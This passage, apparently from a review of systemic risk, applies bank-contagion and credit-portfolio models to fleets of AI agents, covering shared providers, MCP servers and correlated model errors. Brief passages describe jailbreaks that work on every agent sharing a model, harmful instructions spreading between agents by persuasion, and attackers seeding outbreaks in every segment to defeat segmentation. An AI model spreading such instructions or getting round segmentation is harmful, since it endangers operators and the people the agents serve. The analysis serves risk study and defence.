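The reversal also affects which banks a regulator should watch. Common measures of a bank's centrality assume linear effects. For large shocks, Acemoglu and colleagues instead use "harmonic distance". A bank's harmonic distance from a failed bank is 1 plus the average distance of its debtors from the failed bank, weighted by how much each debtor owes it. If a shock is so large that the failed bank cannot pay even its outside creditors, every bank within a certain harmonic distance of it also defaults.

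### Noisy members and steady ones

Differences between banks can also raise or lower the risk in Fouque and Sun's lending model. *The effect of heterogeneity on flocking behavior and systemic risk* (Fang, Sun and Spiliopoulos, 2017) gives each bank its own noise strength σᵢ and its own rate aᵢ of moving towards the average. If all the rates are equal, the chance that the average of all banks falls to the default level depends on the noise only through the mean of σᵢ², so a homogeneous model with the same mean gives the right answer.

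The result changes when the rates differ. Fang and colleagues simulated ten banks. Two respond slowly (a = 1), five faster (a = 10) and three very fast (a = 100). The five middle banks always have a noise level of σ = 1. In one version, the slow banks have the most noise (σ = 2) and the very fast ones the least (σ = 0.5). The other version swaps these two values.

| Banks with the most noise | Mean of σ² | Chance that the average falls to −0.7, if all rates were equal | Simulated chance that all ten default |
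|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.375 | 5.9% | 26.1% |
| Very fast | 1.75 | 9.4% | 1.2% |

If lending is fast, the average reaches −0.7 about as often as all ten banks default, so the last two columns are roughly comparable. The equal-rate model ranks the two systems in the wrong order. It understates the first system's risk by a factor of about four and overstates the second's by about eight.

This happens because the slow banks have the most influence on the level the banks share. The lending terms cancel in the sum of Xᵢ/aᵢ over all banks, so that sum changes only through noise. When the banks move together, their common level is therefore a weighted average, with each bank's weight proportional to 1/aᵢ. The two slow banks carry 79% of the weight, which effectively makes them hubs, even though every bank counts equally in the average that the others follow. The risk to the whole system is therefore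 higher when the slow banks are noisy and lower when they are calm.

### Evenly spread loans on paper

Central banks face the evening-out problem in practice because they often know only how much each bank lends and borrows in total. The usual remedy is the maximum-entropy method, which spreads each bank's lending as evenly as its own total and those of its borrowers allow. Apart from a correction to stop banks from lending to themselves, the estimated loan from bank i to bank j is

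(total lending of i) × (total borrowing of j) / (total lending of all banks).

This keeps the differences in size between banks but removes the pattern of who lends to whom.

Mistrulli, in *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market*, tested the method with actual loans between Italian banks. The evenly spread loans usually produced less contagion than the real ones, but sometimes produced more, depending on the structure of the loans, how much creditors recovered and how much capital the banks had.

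Concentrating a loss on a few banks can cause more failures or fewer, depending on the size of the loss. Suppose a bank defaults on its debts to other banks, its creditors recover nothing, and each of the 24 other banks has capital of 4. If the bank owes 80, an even spread costs each of the others 3.3 and none fails, whereas four creditors owed 20 each would all fail. If it owes 120, an even spread costs each bank 5 and all 24 fail. If the 120 is owed to only four creditors, those four fail, but no others do if the four owe nothing to other banks. With a recovery rate of 40%, the even spread of the 120 would cost each bank only 3, and none would fail.

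Real interbank lending is far from even. *Interbank tiering and money center banks* (Craig and von Peter, 2010) uses German records of every loan of at least €1.5 million or 10% of the lender's liable capital. In the second quarter of 2003, the 1,802 active banks had about 20,000 lending links, or 0.61% of those possible. The maximum-entropy method would have produced about three million.

Craig and von Peter looked for an ideal pattern in which core banks all lend to one another and connect the remaining banks, which do not lend to one another. The best fit had a core of 45 banks with 66% of the possible links between them, more than a hundred times the density of the whole network. Departures from the ideal pattern amounted to 12.2% of the links. When Craig and von Peter fitted the same pattern to simulated networks, the departures were at least 98% in 1,000 Erdős–Rényi networks of the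 same size and density, and at least 20% in 1,000 networks with power-law links. A network with hubs therefore describes the lending better than an even one, but still misses part of the structure.

The core was also stable, with 94% of core banks staying in it from one quarter to the next. Craig and von Peter (2014) found strong evidence of the same tiered structure in data for about 2,000 banks from 1999 to 2012. Small German banks deal mainly with the core, and the rewiring experiments of Caccioli and colleagues suggest that this structure makes the failure of a random small bank less likely to spread, but they do not suggest the same for a core bank.

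Rama Cont, Amal Moussa and Edson Santos used Brazilian institutions' actual exposures and capital levels from 2007 and 2008 to measure each institution's importance. Their contagion index is the capital the system is expected to lose when a market-wide shock causes an institution to default and weakens others. An institution's importance depended not only on its size but also on the network and on how concentrated other institutions' exposures to it were.

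In other comparisons, the pattern of loans matters less for the system as a whole. Zedda and De Lisa (2012), in *The role of contagion in financial crises*, simulated losses for samples of banks from four European countries, using maximum-entropy loans and more concentrated ones. Concentration affected the results, but even large changes in the pattern of loans had little effect on the probability distribution of losses. Zedda (2014), in *The determinants of interbank contagion*, reports that these patterns significantly affect how much the estimates vary, particularly in banking systems where contagion is intense.

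*Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) helps to reconcile these findings. A suitable maximum-entropy model usually estimated total systemic risk well, but its estimates differed significantly from the observed risk after Lehman Brothers collapsed and after the European Central Bank made very long-term loans to banks in 2012. Individual banks' positions in the network typically made them more or less risky than their balance sheets implied. A good fit in calm years is therefore weak evidence that an average will describe a crisis accurately, and even weaker evidence that it will describe a particular bank.

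### How far can default losses spread?

Some economists doubt that losses on interbank loans alone can cause much damage. Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young (2015) derived a limit on the probability of contagion, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that this limit does not depend on the network.

Eisenberg and Noe's payment rules lead to such a limit in a few steps. Suppose a bank with capital w loses X on its outside assets and owes a share β of its debts to other banks. Its capital absorbs the first w. Creditors share the remaining X − w in proportion to their claims, so β × (X − w) falls on other banks. Default destroys no further value under these rules, so later defaults only pass this loss along. Even if some of it returns to the first bank, the loss can topple a given group of otherwise healthy banks only if

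X ≥ w + (combined capital of the group) / β.

The condition does not contain the pattern of loans.

In Gai and Kapadia's simulations, a typical bank has debts of 96 and owes 20 of that to other banks, so β is 0.21. It has capital of 4 and outside assets of 80. It must lose at least 23.2, or 29% of its outside assets, to make even one similar bank fail. The second bank's capital loss of 4 is small compared with the original loss. If the first bank loses all its outside assets, about 15.8 of the loss reaches other banks, enough to make at most three of them fail.

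The same reasoning limits the total damage when many banks suffer losses at once. If each bank owes at most a share β of its debts to other banks, each round of unpaid debts is at most β times the one before. Total unpaid debts are then at most 1/(1 − β) times those the outside losses alone would cause. For β = 0.21, contagion adds at most about 27%.

Yet in Gai and Kapadia's simulations, one failure could bring down the whole system, because creditors recover nothing and each default destroys more value. Much of the disagreement over the danger of contagion therefore concerns how much value a default destroys and how long creditors must wait for their money.

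Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model has no outside creditors who are paid first, which implicitly limits the size of the shocks and so the extent of contagion. If depositors are paid first, a loss of 24 at the typical bank above wipes out all 20 that it owes to other banks, which equals the combined capital of five of them. If all creditors rank equally, only 4.2 of the same loss reaches other banks.

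Another reply is that the largest losses may not spread through loans. When a troubled bank sells assets quickly, their price falls, and every other bank that holds them loses money. For the typical bank above, a 5% fall in the price of its outside assets uses up all its capital. Lenders who fear a default can also refuse to renew short-term loans, which forces the borrower to sell assets. Bad news about one bank can reduce confidence in others with similar assets, even if they have never dealt with it. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of contagion models, cites work on fire sales, overlapping portfolios, liquidity risk and how several channels interact.

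Despite these replies, the limit still holds for losses that spread only through loans. If loans are the only channel and defaults destroy little value, treating the loan network as uniform cannot cause a large error in the estimated total loss, because the true network adds little to that total. But a model that represents every loan correctly may still miss most of the risk if it leaves out shared assets.

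### What determines the direction of the error

Whether a model that assumes even connections understates or overstates early contagion depends largely on whether the best-connected members are also easy to topple. In the network with 42-link hubs, following a random link leads to a node with 22 further links on average. Under the 0.18 threshold, that node fails with probability 0.475. If a node's fragility were unrelated to its number of links, R would be the product of these two averages, about 10. The actual R is 0.48, because a single failure cannot topple the nodes that could spread failures widely. Under a fixed transmission probability, a hub is as easy to infect as any other node, and unevenness raises R.

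Whether unevenness lowers the risk for banks depends on whether capital grows with the number of loans. For AI agents, it depends on whether an agent's additional sources can outvote a faulty one or the agent needs all of them to work.

The size of the shock also matters. For the same network, a homogeneous model can underestimate the cascade risk from a mild shock and overestimate it from a severe one.

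Even where hubs protect against random failures, the average size of a cascade depends on how often a hub fails first. In the threshold network, when the first node to fail is chosen at random, it is a hub one time in twenty, and about 3.6 other nodes fail on average. If the first node to fail were a hub half the time, the average would be about 20.

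## Shared dependencies as common shocks

A cascade spreads from agent to agent, whereas a common shock hits many agents at once. If each corrupted agent corrupts 0.5 others on average (a branching ratio of 0.5), one initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including the first. If a model that 5,000 agents depend on goes down, all 5,000 fail, even if the branching ratio is zero.

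Such events are a normal part of running AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure problems were the main cause of the incidents it examined at Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. All of these failures arise on the provider's side and can disrupt thousands of customer requests. Besides outages, Nagaraj and Lee also count bad model updates as common shocks, along with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) that work on every agent built on the same model.

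### What averages out in a loan portfolio

Banks have long had a similar problem with borrowers who never deal with one another but all suffer in a recession. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives each borrower i a score

Xᵢ = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ,

where Y is the state of the economy, Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and all of these follow independent standard normal distributions. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold, set so that the overall probability of default is p.

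Once Y is known, the borrowers are independent, and each defaults with probability

p(Y) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In a very large portfolio, the share of loans that default is practically equal to p(Y). The borrowers' separate accidents average out, but Y does not, however many loans the bank adds.

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.4, the default rate is 0.13% when the economy is in its middle state, Y = 0. It rises to 1.4% at Y = −1, 8.5% at Y = −2 and 29% at Y = −3. The portfolio has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than about 32%. That loss is 11.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution at the same probability. If the defaults were independent, a very large portfolio would lose 1% every time.

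*Structured climate financing* (2020) notes that this idealised portfolio is the basis of the "Basel II" formula for bank capital. *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) proves the result for a much wider class of portfolios. Loans may differ in size, probability of default and expected loss, and they may share any finite number of factors with any joint distribution. As the portfolio grows, its loss approaches its expected value given those factors, provided that the losses on individual loans are independent given the factors and no single loan keeps a significant share of the portfolio.

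The effect of separate failures fades quickly as a portfolio grows. In one of Gordy's examples, a portfolio contains equal loans that each default with probability 1.25%. The loss it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding is 5.2% for 200 loans, 4.9% for 1,000 and 4.8% for infinitely many. Almost all of the risk in the larger portfolios comes from the shared factor.

### The concentration index

Vasicek also states that unequal loans average out exactly when the sum of their squared shares of the portfolio approaches zero. This sum is the concentration index, or Herfindahl index, and its reciprocal is the effective number of loans. For n equal loans, the index is 1/n and the effective number is n. One bank's portfolio had 479 loans, the largest making up 8.7% of the total. Its index was 0.039, so it was as concentrated as a portfolio of about 26 equal loans.

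For a finite portfolio, Vasicek suggests replacing ρ with ρ + δ(1 − ρ), where δ is the index. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, a portfolio of many small loans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing more than about 7.8%. An index of 0.039 raises that threshold to 10.0%.

In a fleet of 10,000 agents that do equal amounts of work, the index over agents is 0.0001, the lowest possible value for a fleet of that size. However, the relevant shares may be those of the providers. Gordy considers a group of borrowers who all depend on a local factor, such as conditions in one region. A model can ignore that factor only if the group is so small that, counted as a single loan, it would not dominate the portfolio. By the same reasoning, a model of a fleet can ignore a provider's outages only if all the agents that use that provider together make up a trivial share of the fleet.

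### Ten thousand agents and their providers

Suppose each of the 10,000 agents relies on one provider, and each provider is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. When a provider is down, all the agents that rely on it fail. The table compares three cases: 23 providers of equal size, 23 providers of very unequal size, and a fleet whose agents fail independently.

| Fleet | Average daily loss | Concentration index | Loss exceeded on at most 5% of days | Average loss on the worst 5% of days | Chance of losing 10% or more |
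|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | 1% | 0.0001 | 1.2% | 1.2% | practically zero |
| 23 equal providers | 1% | 0.043 | 4.3% | 6.4% | 1 in 660 |
| Shares of 50%, 20%, 10% and twenty of 1% | 1% | 0.302 | 1.0% | 17% | 1 in 34 |

The index of 0.302 (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.002) is the probability that two agents chosen at random use the same provider. The unequal fleet has 23 contracts but only 3.3 effective providers.

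The 17% figure is the sum of the providers' contributions. The largest provider is down on 1% of days, which is a fifth of the worst 5%, so it contributes a fifth of its 50% share, or 10 percentage points. By the same calculation, the providers with shares of 20% and 10% contribute 4 and 2 points. The twenty small providers add nearly 1 point.

Both fleets with 23 providers have no agent failures on 79% of days, because that is the chance that all 23 providers are working. They differ in how many agents fail on the other days.

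The fourth column shows the 95% "value at risk", the measure that banks have traditionally used to set capital. It ranks the most concentrated fleet as the safest. Outages at the three largest providers occur on about 3% of days in total, so they fall within the worst 5% of days, and the measure depends only on the loss at the boundary of that 5%, however large the losses beyond it. Gordy describes the same defect in credit models, where value at risk can shrink as losses become more dependent on one another. He also proves that the large-portfolio result holds for expected shortfall.

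Expected shortfall can also miss the risk of relying on one provider. The average loss on the worst 5% of days is 20% whether the whole fleet uses one provider or is split equally among five, because the five providers' outages all fit into those days. On the worst 1% of days, the average loss is 100% with one provider and 22% with five.

The concentration index does not determine the tail, either. If providers fail independently with probability p, the variance of the daily loss is p × (1 − p) times the index, but two fleets with the same variance can have different worst days. Suppose one provider has 55% of the agents and the rest are spread over very many tiny providers. The index is again about 0.30, yet the average loss on the worst 5% of days is about 11.5% instead of 17%.

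An index also depends on which layer of the dependency network it measures. Suppose the 23 equal providers all rent computers from the same cloud company, which is down on 0.5% of days. Suppose also that their own faults are half as frequent as before. Each agent still fails on 1% of days and the index over providers is still 0.043, but the average loss on the worst 5% of days rises from 6.4% to about 14%, because an outage at the cloud company stops the whole fleet.

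### An average for each provider's users

In the credit network with 42-link hubs, an analyst could find the correct threshold for cascades by averaging the hubs and the remaining nodes separately. The natural equivalent for AI agents is to calculate a separate average for each provider's users.

If an analyst averages failures separately for each provider and then treats the agents as independent given those averages, the total number of failures has exactly the same distribution as in a fleet without shared providers. The largest provider has 5,000 users, each with a 1% probability of failing, so an average of 50 fail. The average is 20 for the second provider, 10 for the third and 1 for each of the small ones. These averages add up to 100, or 1% of the fleet.

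Class averages helped in the credit network because hubs and other nodes had different averages. They don't help here because every provider's users have the same average of 1%. The risk comes from the 5,000 users failing together, which makes the number of failures among them either 0 or 5,000 and never close to the average of 50.

The correct calculation considers each combination of provider outages separately. It sums the affected shares to get the loss, then weights that loss by the probability of the combination. If agents also fail independently, those failures average out within each combination, as in Vasicek's portfolio. A partial mean field likewise keeps the hubs' actual states and averages the rest.

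The next table shows the estimated loss on the worst 5% of days in the unequal fleet under each simplification.

| | Outages replaced by their average | Outages left random |
|---|---|---|
| Providers treated as equal | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| True shares | 1.2% | 17% |

Knowing exactly which agents use which provider changes the estimate only if the analyst models outages as random instead of averaging over them. In that case, using the true shares raises the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

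### Common noise from many small sources

Mathematicians call the corresponding theorem conditional propagation of chaos. *A note on Lévy-driven McKean-Vlasov SDEs under monotonicity* (2024) explains that, as the population grows, members that all receive the same noise become independent given the path of that noise.

Common noise can also arise within the population. Bally and Löcherbach (2026), in *Emergence of Common Noise*, study populations in which every member is exposed to the sum of many small random contributions from the others. Their motivating example is a network of neurons, each receiving many tiny signals. If each of N contributions is of order 1/√N, no single one matters in the limit, but their sum keeps a fixed variance and affects every member. With contributions of order 1/N, as in the standard mean-field model, the random part of the sum would vanish. Bally and Löcherbach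 prove that the squared distance between the true population and one whose members are independent given the common noise is at most of order 1/N.

A shared service that runs close to its limit could produce the same effect. Suppose 10,000 agents each independently send it a request at a given moment with probability one half. The number of requests averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. If the service can handle 5,100, it is overloaded about 2.3% of the time, and then all its users suffer. With a million agents and a capacity of 501,000, the chance of an overload is still 2.3%. A capacity of 510,000, which keeps the original 2% margin, would practically eliminate overloads. Whether independent behaviour averages out therefore depends on how much capacity the operator adds as the fleet grows.

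### Banks that hold the same assets

The closest banking counterpart to a shared provider is an asset that many banks hold. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) models a random network linking banks to the assets they own. Each bank has capital equal to 4% of its balance sheet, divides 80% of the balance sheet equally among its assets, and holds the other 20% in cash.

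In one set of simulations, a randomly chosen asset loses 35% of its value. A bank that holds this asset among k assets loses 0.8 × 0.35/k of its balance sheet, which exceeds its capital if k is 6 or less. All the asset's owners with six or fewer assets therefore fail at once, like the users of a failed provider.

In the second stage, each failed bank sells everything it owns. Selling a tenth of an asset lowers its price by 10%, and larger sales lower it further. If a failed bank held a quarter of some other asset, the price of that asset falls by about 23%, enough to ruin another bank that owns up to four assets. The newly ruined bank sells too, and the losses spread to assets and banks that the original shock did not touch.

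Caccioli and colleagues also started simulations with the failure of a random bank instead of a fall in the value of a random asset. The probability of a large cascade changed, but the range of networks in which one could happen and its average size did not. In this model, the network therefore determines how far a cascade spreads, whichever of the two shocks starts it.

Increasing diversification first made large cascades possible by connecting the banks, then prevented them by making each asset a small part of every portfolio. Just below the level of diversification at which cascades disappeared, they were rare but caused nearly all the banks to fail. The simulated networks were evenly random, like those of Gai and Kapadia, but the method can also handle assets with very unequal numbers of owners.

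### A floor that fleet size does not lower

Nagaraj and Lee apply both ideas, shared factors and contagion, to AI agents. Their monograph is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve. They chose all its numbers for illustration and estimated none from data.

Their first theorem gives the formula M × p/(1 − τ) + μ from the first section for the expected shortfall of a very large fleet. The proof follows Vasicek's reasoning. The average harm per agent is the common shock plus the average of the individual accidents, and the second part approaches its mean μ as the fleet grows. The shock either happens or does not. If its probability p is no larger than the worst share of cases, 1 − τ, every occurrence falls within that share, and dividing by 1 − τ gives the result. The excess over the average harm is

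M × p × τ / (1 − τ).

With M = 1, p = 0.03, μ = 0.15 and τ = 0.95, the average harm is 0.18 and the floor is 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

The theorem assumes one shock for the whole fleet. Adding providers can lower the floor if their faults are independent and their shares are similar, but adding agents cannot. In the provider example, the average loss on the worst 5% of days was 20% with one provider, 17% with unequal providers and 6.4% with equal ones. These values would be nearly the same with a million agents.

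For irreversible harm, such as the deletion of a database without a backup, Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar floor. It is the sum of a baseline, the harm that occurs even without the shock, and a term proportional to both the share of the fleet that the shock can reach and the part of the dangerous ability that the operator has left in place. In their example, the baseline is 0.01 and the floor is 0.304, and halving the exposed share lowers the floor to 0.157. An operator can reduce the exposed share by releasing a model update to part of the fleet first. Review does not affect the floor, but only because the theorem assumes that it comes after the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that reviewers who can block some actions would weaken the result.

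The probability p is hard to estimate because, as they point out, an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none. If p were 0.3%, a fleet would still have a 5% chance of running for 1,000 days without such an event. With M = 1, that value of p alone implies an average loss of 6% on the worst 5% of days.

### Shocks that also spread

The second theorem concerns contagion and assumes an Erdős–Rényi network. If each agent has c links on average and a failure passes along each with probability q, the branching ratio is β = c × q. When β is above 1, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the fleet that solves

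S = 1 − e^(−βS).

The average number of links per agent is not enough to certify a fleet as safe unless its network is known to be even. An average of 4 links and a transmission probability of 0.2 give β = 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1, but in the network with 42-link hubs the same two values produced a branching ratio of 4.4 and outbreaks that reached 26% of the nodes.

The branching ratio of 0.8 can also understate the risk in an even network if the measurement leaves out a channel. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared passwords, from persuasion by text between agents. If persuasion adds 0.4 to the branching ratio, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. The values add only if a persuaded agent can pass on the technical fault as well as the message. If it can pass on only the message, the branching ratio is the larger of the two values,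 0.8, and the fleet remains below the threshold.

Even below the threshold, contagion enlarges a common shock. When a shock directly strikes a share g of an evenly linked fleet, the final share of failures ρ solves

ρ = 1 − (1 − g) × e^(−βρ).

Nagaraj and Lee use this equation to model how exposure to a harmful instruction spreads, but it describes the spread of failures equally well. The table gives its results for the unequal providers with β = 0.8, assuming that agents' links do not depend on their providers.

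| Provider that goes down | Agents it strikes directly | Agents that fail in the end |
|---|---|---|
| One of the small ones | 1% | 4.5% |
| Third largest | 10% | 28% |
| Second largest | 20% | 44% |
| Largest | 50% | 72% |

Contagion raises the average daily loss from 1% to about 2.3%, and the average loss on the worst 5% of days from 17% to about 32%. A model of outages alone would miss almost half of the loss on those days, and a model of contagion from one failed agent would miss nearly all of it, since such a failure leads to only five failures on average.

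The combination also weakens segmentation, a common safeguard. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing a fleet into m isolated segments of equal size limits an outbreak from a single agent to S/m of the fleet. With β = 2 and four segments, the limit is 20% instead of 80%. They warn that this limit does not hold against an attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment. An outage at a provider with users in every segment also starts an outbreak in each one.

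### Agents that respond to one another

Nagaraj and Lee then let agents react to what the others do. The harm from agent k is

Lₖ = common shock + λ × (average harm from the other agents) + individual accident,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent follows the rest. Averaged over all agents, "the average harm from the others" is simply the fleet average. The fleet average therefore equals the shock and the average accident plus λ times itself, and solving for it multiplies both by 1/(1 − λ).

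With λ = 0.6, this factor is 2.5, and the floor of 0.75 in the earlier example rises to 1.875. Without a common shock, the average harm rises by the same factor but the floor equals the average, so a constant tendency to follow others magnifies a shared risk but does not create one.

Another theorem assumes that λ rises under stress and that the agents share no model. Individual accidents average 0.15. In calm conditions, λ is 0.1 and the fleet average settles at 0.15/0.9 = 0.167. Under stress, which occurs 3% of the time, λ is 0.6 and the average is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. The expected shortfall for the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, against an overall average of 0.173, and adding agents does not reduce the gap.

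Replacing λ with its long-run average of 0.115 produces a constant predicted harm of about 0.169, which is close to the true average but hides all the variation. Giving each agent a different model would not help, because the agents already have no model in common.

The agents do share their surroundings, however, and the result requires stress to reach all of them at once. It also requires stress to make agents follow one another more, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. Herding experiments with language models have measured how readily agents follow others, but Nagaraj and Lee know of none that tests whether agents do so more under stress. If they do not, only the constant multiplier remains.

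If the conjecture is true, operators could limit the effect by splitting the fleet into groups that respond only to their own members. In the example, expected shortfall exceeds the average by 0.119 with one group, 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. These figures assume that stress hits each group independently, but a market-wide disturbance would hit every group at once.

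## How concentrated the dependencies of AI agents are

The harm a shared provider can do to a fleet of AI agents depends on how many of the agents rely on it. No public dataset records this number for AI agents as a whole, but researchers have measured parts of the dependency network.

### Models, clouds and chips

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the concentration index for successive layers of the AI supply chain. The table also gives the effective number of firms in each layer.

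| Layer | Concentration index | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 0.115 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 0.141 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | 0.417 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 1 | 1 |

Model use and cloud computing both fall below 0.18, the level above which US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated. But the agencies chose that threshold to judge mergers, not joint failures. With a dozen model providers and an index of 0.115, the largest provider could account for about 25% of all use, and an outage there would stop that share.

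The layers that make the chips are far more concentrated, but disruptions there take longer to have an effect. If the only maker of a chipmaking machine stops deliveries, existing data centres keep running, and the shortage affects expansion and replacement over months. Akimitsu likewise sees the threat as losing the input altogether, since a higher price for it barely changes the cost of the final product. The model and cloud layers matter more from day to day for agents already in operation, unless a defect turns up in chips that everyone already uses.

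### Inside one marketplace

The most detailed data on individual models come from OpenRouter, which connects customers to more than four hundred models through a single interface. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. In the median week, the ten largest model versions took 88% of paid revenue. Their contribution to the index would be smallest if their shares were equal, so they contribute at least 10 × 0.088² = 0.077, and there are at most 13 effective versions. The true number is lower because the shares are very unequal.

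The leaders also change quickly. A typical frontier version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch phase and 96% within a year, mostly to newer versions from other developers. A list of the hubs therefore goes out of date within months, even if the index stays the same.

OpenRouter's customers are mainly application developers who want to be able to switch models. Zhang and colleagues note that the data exclude large enterprises with negotiated contracts and the model developers' own consumer products. They expect enterprises to change models more slowly, while consumer products usually move to a new default model on the day of its release.

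*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses account-level data from the same gateway, which it estimates handles about 2% of the world's use of language models. The average account has tried more than five models but sends 79% of its text to one. The index within an account averages 0.73, equivalent to about 1.4 equally used models. These averages give briefly tried accounts the same weight as heavily used ones, and the median account was active on only three days.

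In the same data, 70% of accounts use at least two providers but only 60% use at least two models, so some accounts must be using the same model through different providers. This is common with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same open-weight model differed materially in speed, how much text they accept and how they report errors. Two agents that use the same model through different hosts can have separate outages, but they share any flaw in the model.

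All of these accounts also depend on the gateway, OpenRouter. If it fails, an account that spreads its requests over five models loses access to all five unless it has another route to them.

Whether concentration is rising depends on what is counted. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the text that OpenRouter's customers sent to open models, according to *State of AI* (2026). A year later, no open model had more than 25%. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that ties between AI companies became more concentrated from December 2022 to June 2026, even as the number of companies grew. That study counts relationships without measuring their size, and suggests that weighting companies by revenue would probably show higher concentration. Both trends can hold because customers can spread their use over more open models while business deals cluster around the largest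 companies.

### Libraries, tool servers and data

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to agents, for example to search a database or send a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, identified 19,388 public servers with 177,436 tools. Official servers, those published by registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub, offer only 5% of the tools but account for 58% of recorded downloads (45 million of 78 million).

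Downloads are an imperfect measure of dependence. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records. Those records count installations rather than calls, so a tool that an agent installs once and calls a million times counts the same as one it installs and never uses. They also miss private copies, and servers that agents reach over the internet without installing them.

Servers can share the coding agent that helped write them, as well as a host. Stein found traces of the coding agent Claude Code in the first month of work on 3,770 servers, 19% of the total. If a coding agent tends to make a particular mistake, the same mistake could appear in thousands of servers with different owners and hosts.

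The servers also share software libraries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) states that every MCP server depends on at least one of the protocol's development kits. However, the study counted a server as valid only if it had this dependency, so its sample could not contain an exception. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and found supply-chain "monocultures", in which many servers rely on the same components. It classed over half of the projects as low-value or abandoned, so the number of listed servers overstates how much choice agents have. These counts are not enough to calculate a concentration index for libraries, because they do not show how many running agents load each one.

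*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) measured which networks host the servers that agents reach over the internet. Of 179 server addresses from two public directories, 76 responded, and 65 of those were on the network of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other websites. The resulting concentration index is 0.736, or 1.4 effective networks.

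The sampling inflates this figure. Sohail took 150 of the addresses from the directory of one hosting platform, Smithery, and all 56 that responded were on that platform's own domain. Their common domain suggests that all 56 are on Cloudflare. If so, 9 of the other 20 are too, and the index for those 20 is 0.275, or 3.6 effective networks. Both samples are tiny compared with the estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses in May 2026 cited in *Exposed by Design* (2026), and neither is weighted by use.

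The evidence is weakest for search engines and data sources. Stein groups web search with databases, monitoring and sensors in a category that makes up 32% of downloads, so the figure doesn't show the share of any particular search engine. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most frequently named outside providers in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. The survey covered all kinds of AI, not only agents, and counted a small contract the same as a large one.

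### Are different models separate dependencies?

Two models from different companies usually run on different servers, so an outage at one company need not affect the other, but both models can still give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

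Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but accuracy mattered more. In the first set, the fitted agreement rate is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. It is 2 percentage points higher if they come from the same company, and about 74% if they come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure that takes account of the probability a model gives to each answer.

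Kim and colleagues simulated employers that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Part of the gap is justified, because accurate rankings should agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

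Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k models with average correlation φ, the effective number of independent votes is

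k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Joint failures differ even more from what independence would predict. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about 1 item in 25,000. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, about 1 in 20. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

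Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecast errors are partly correlated because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared some confident errors, though too few to rule out chance.

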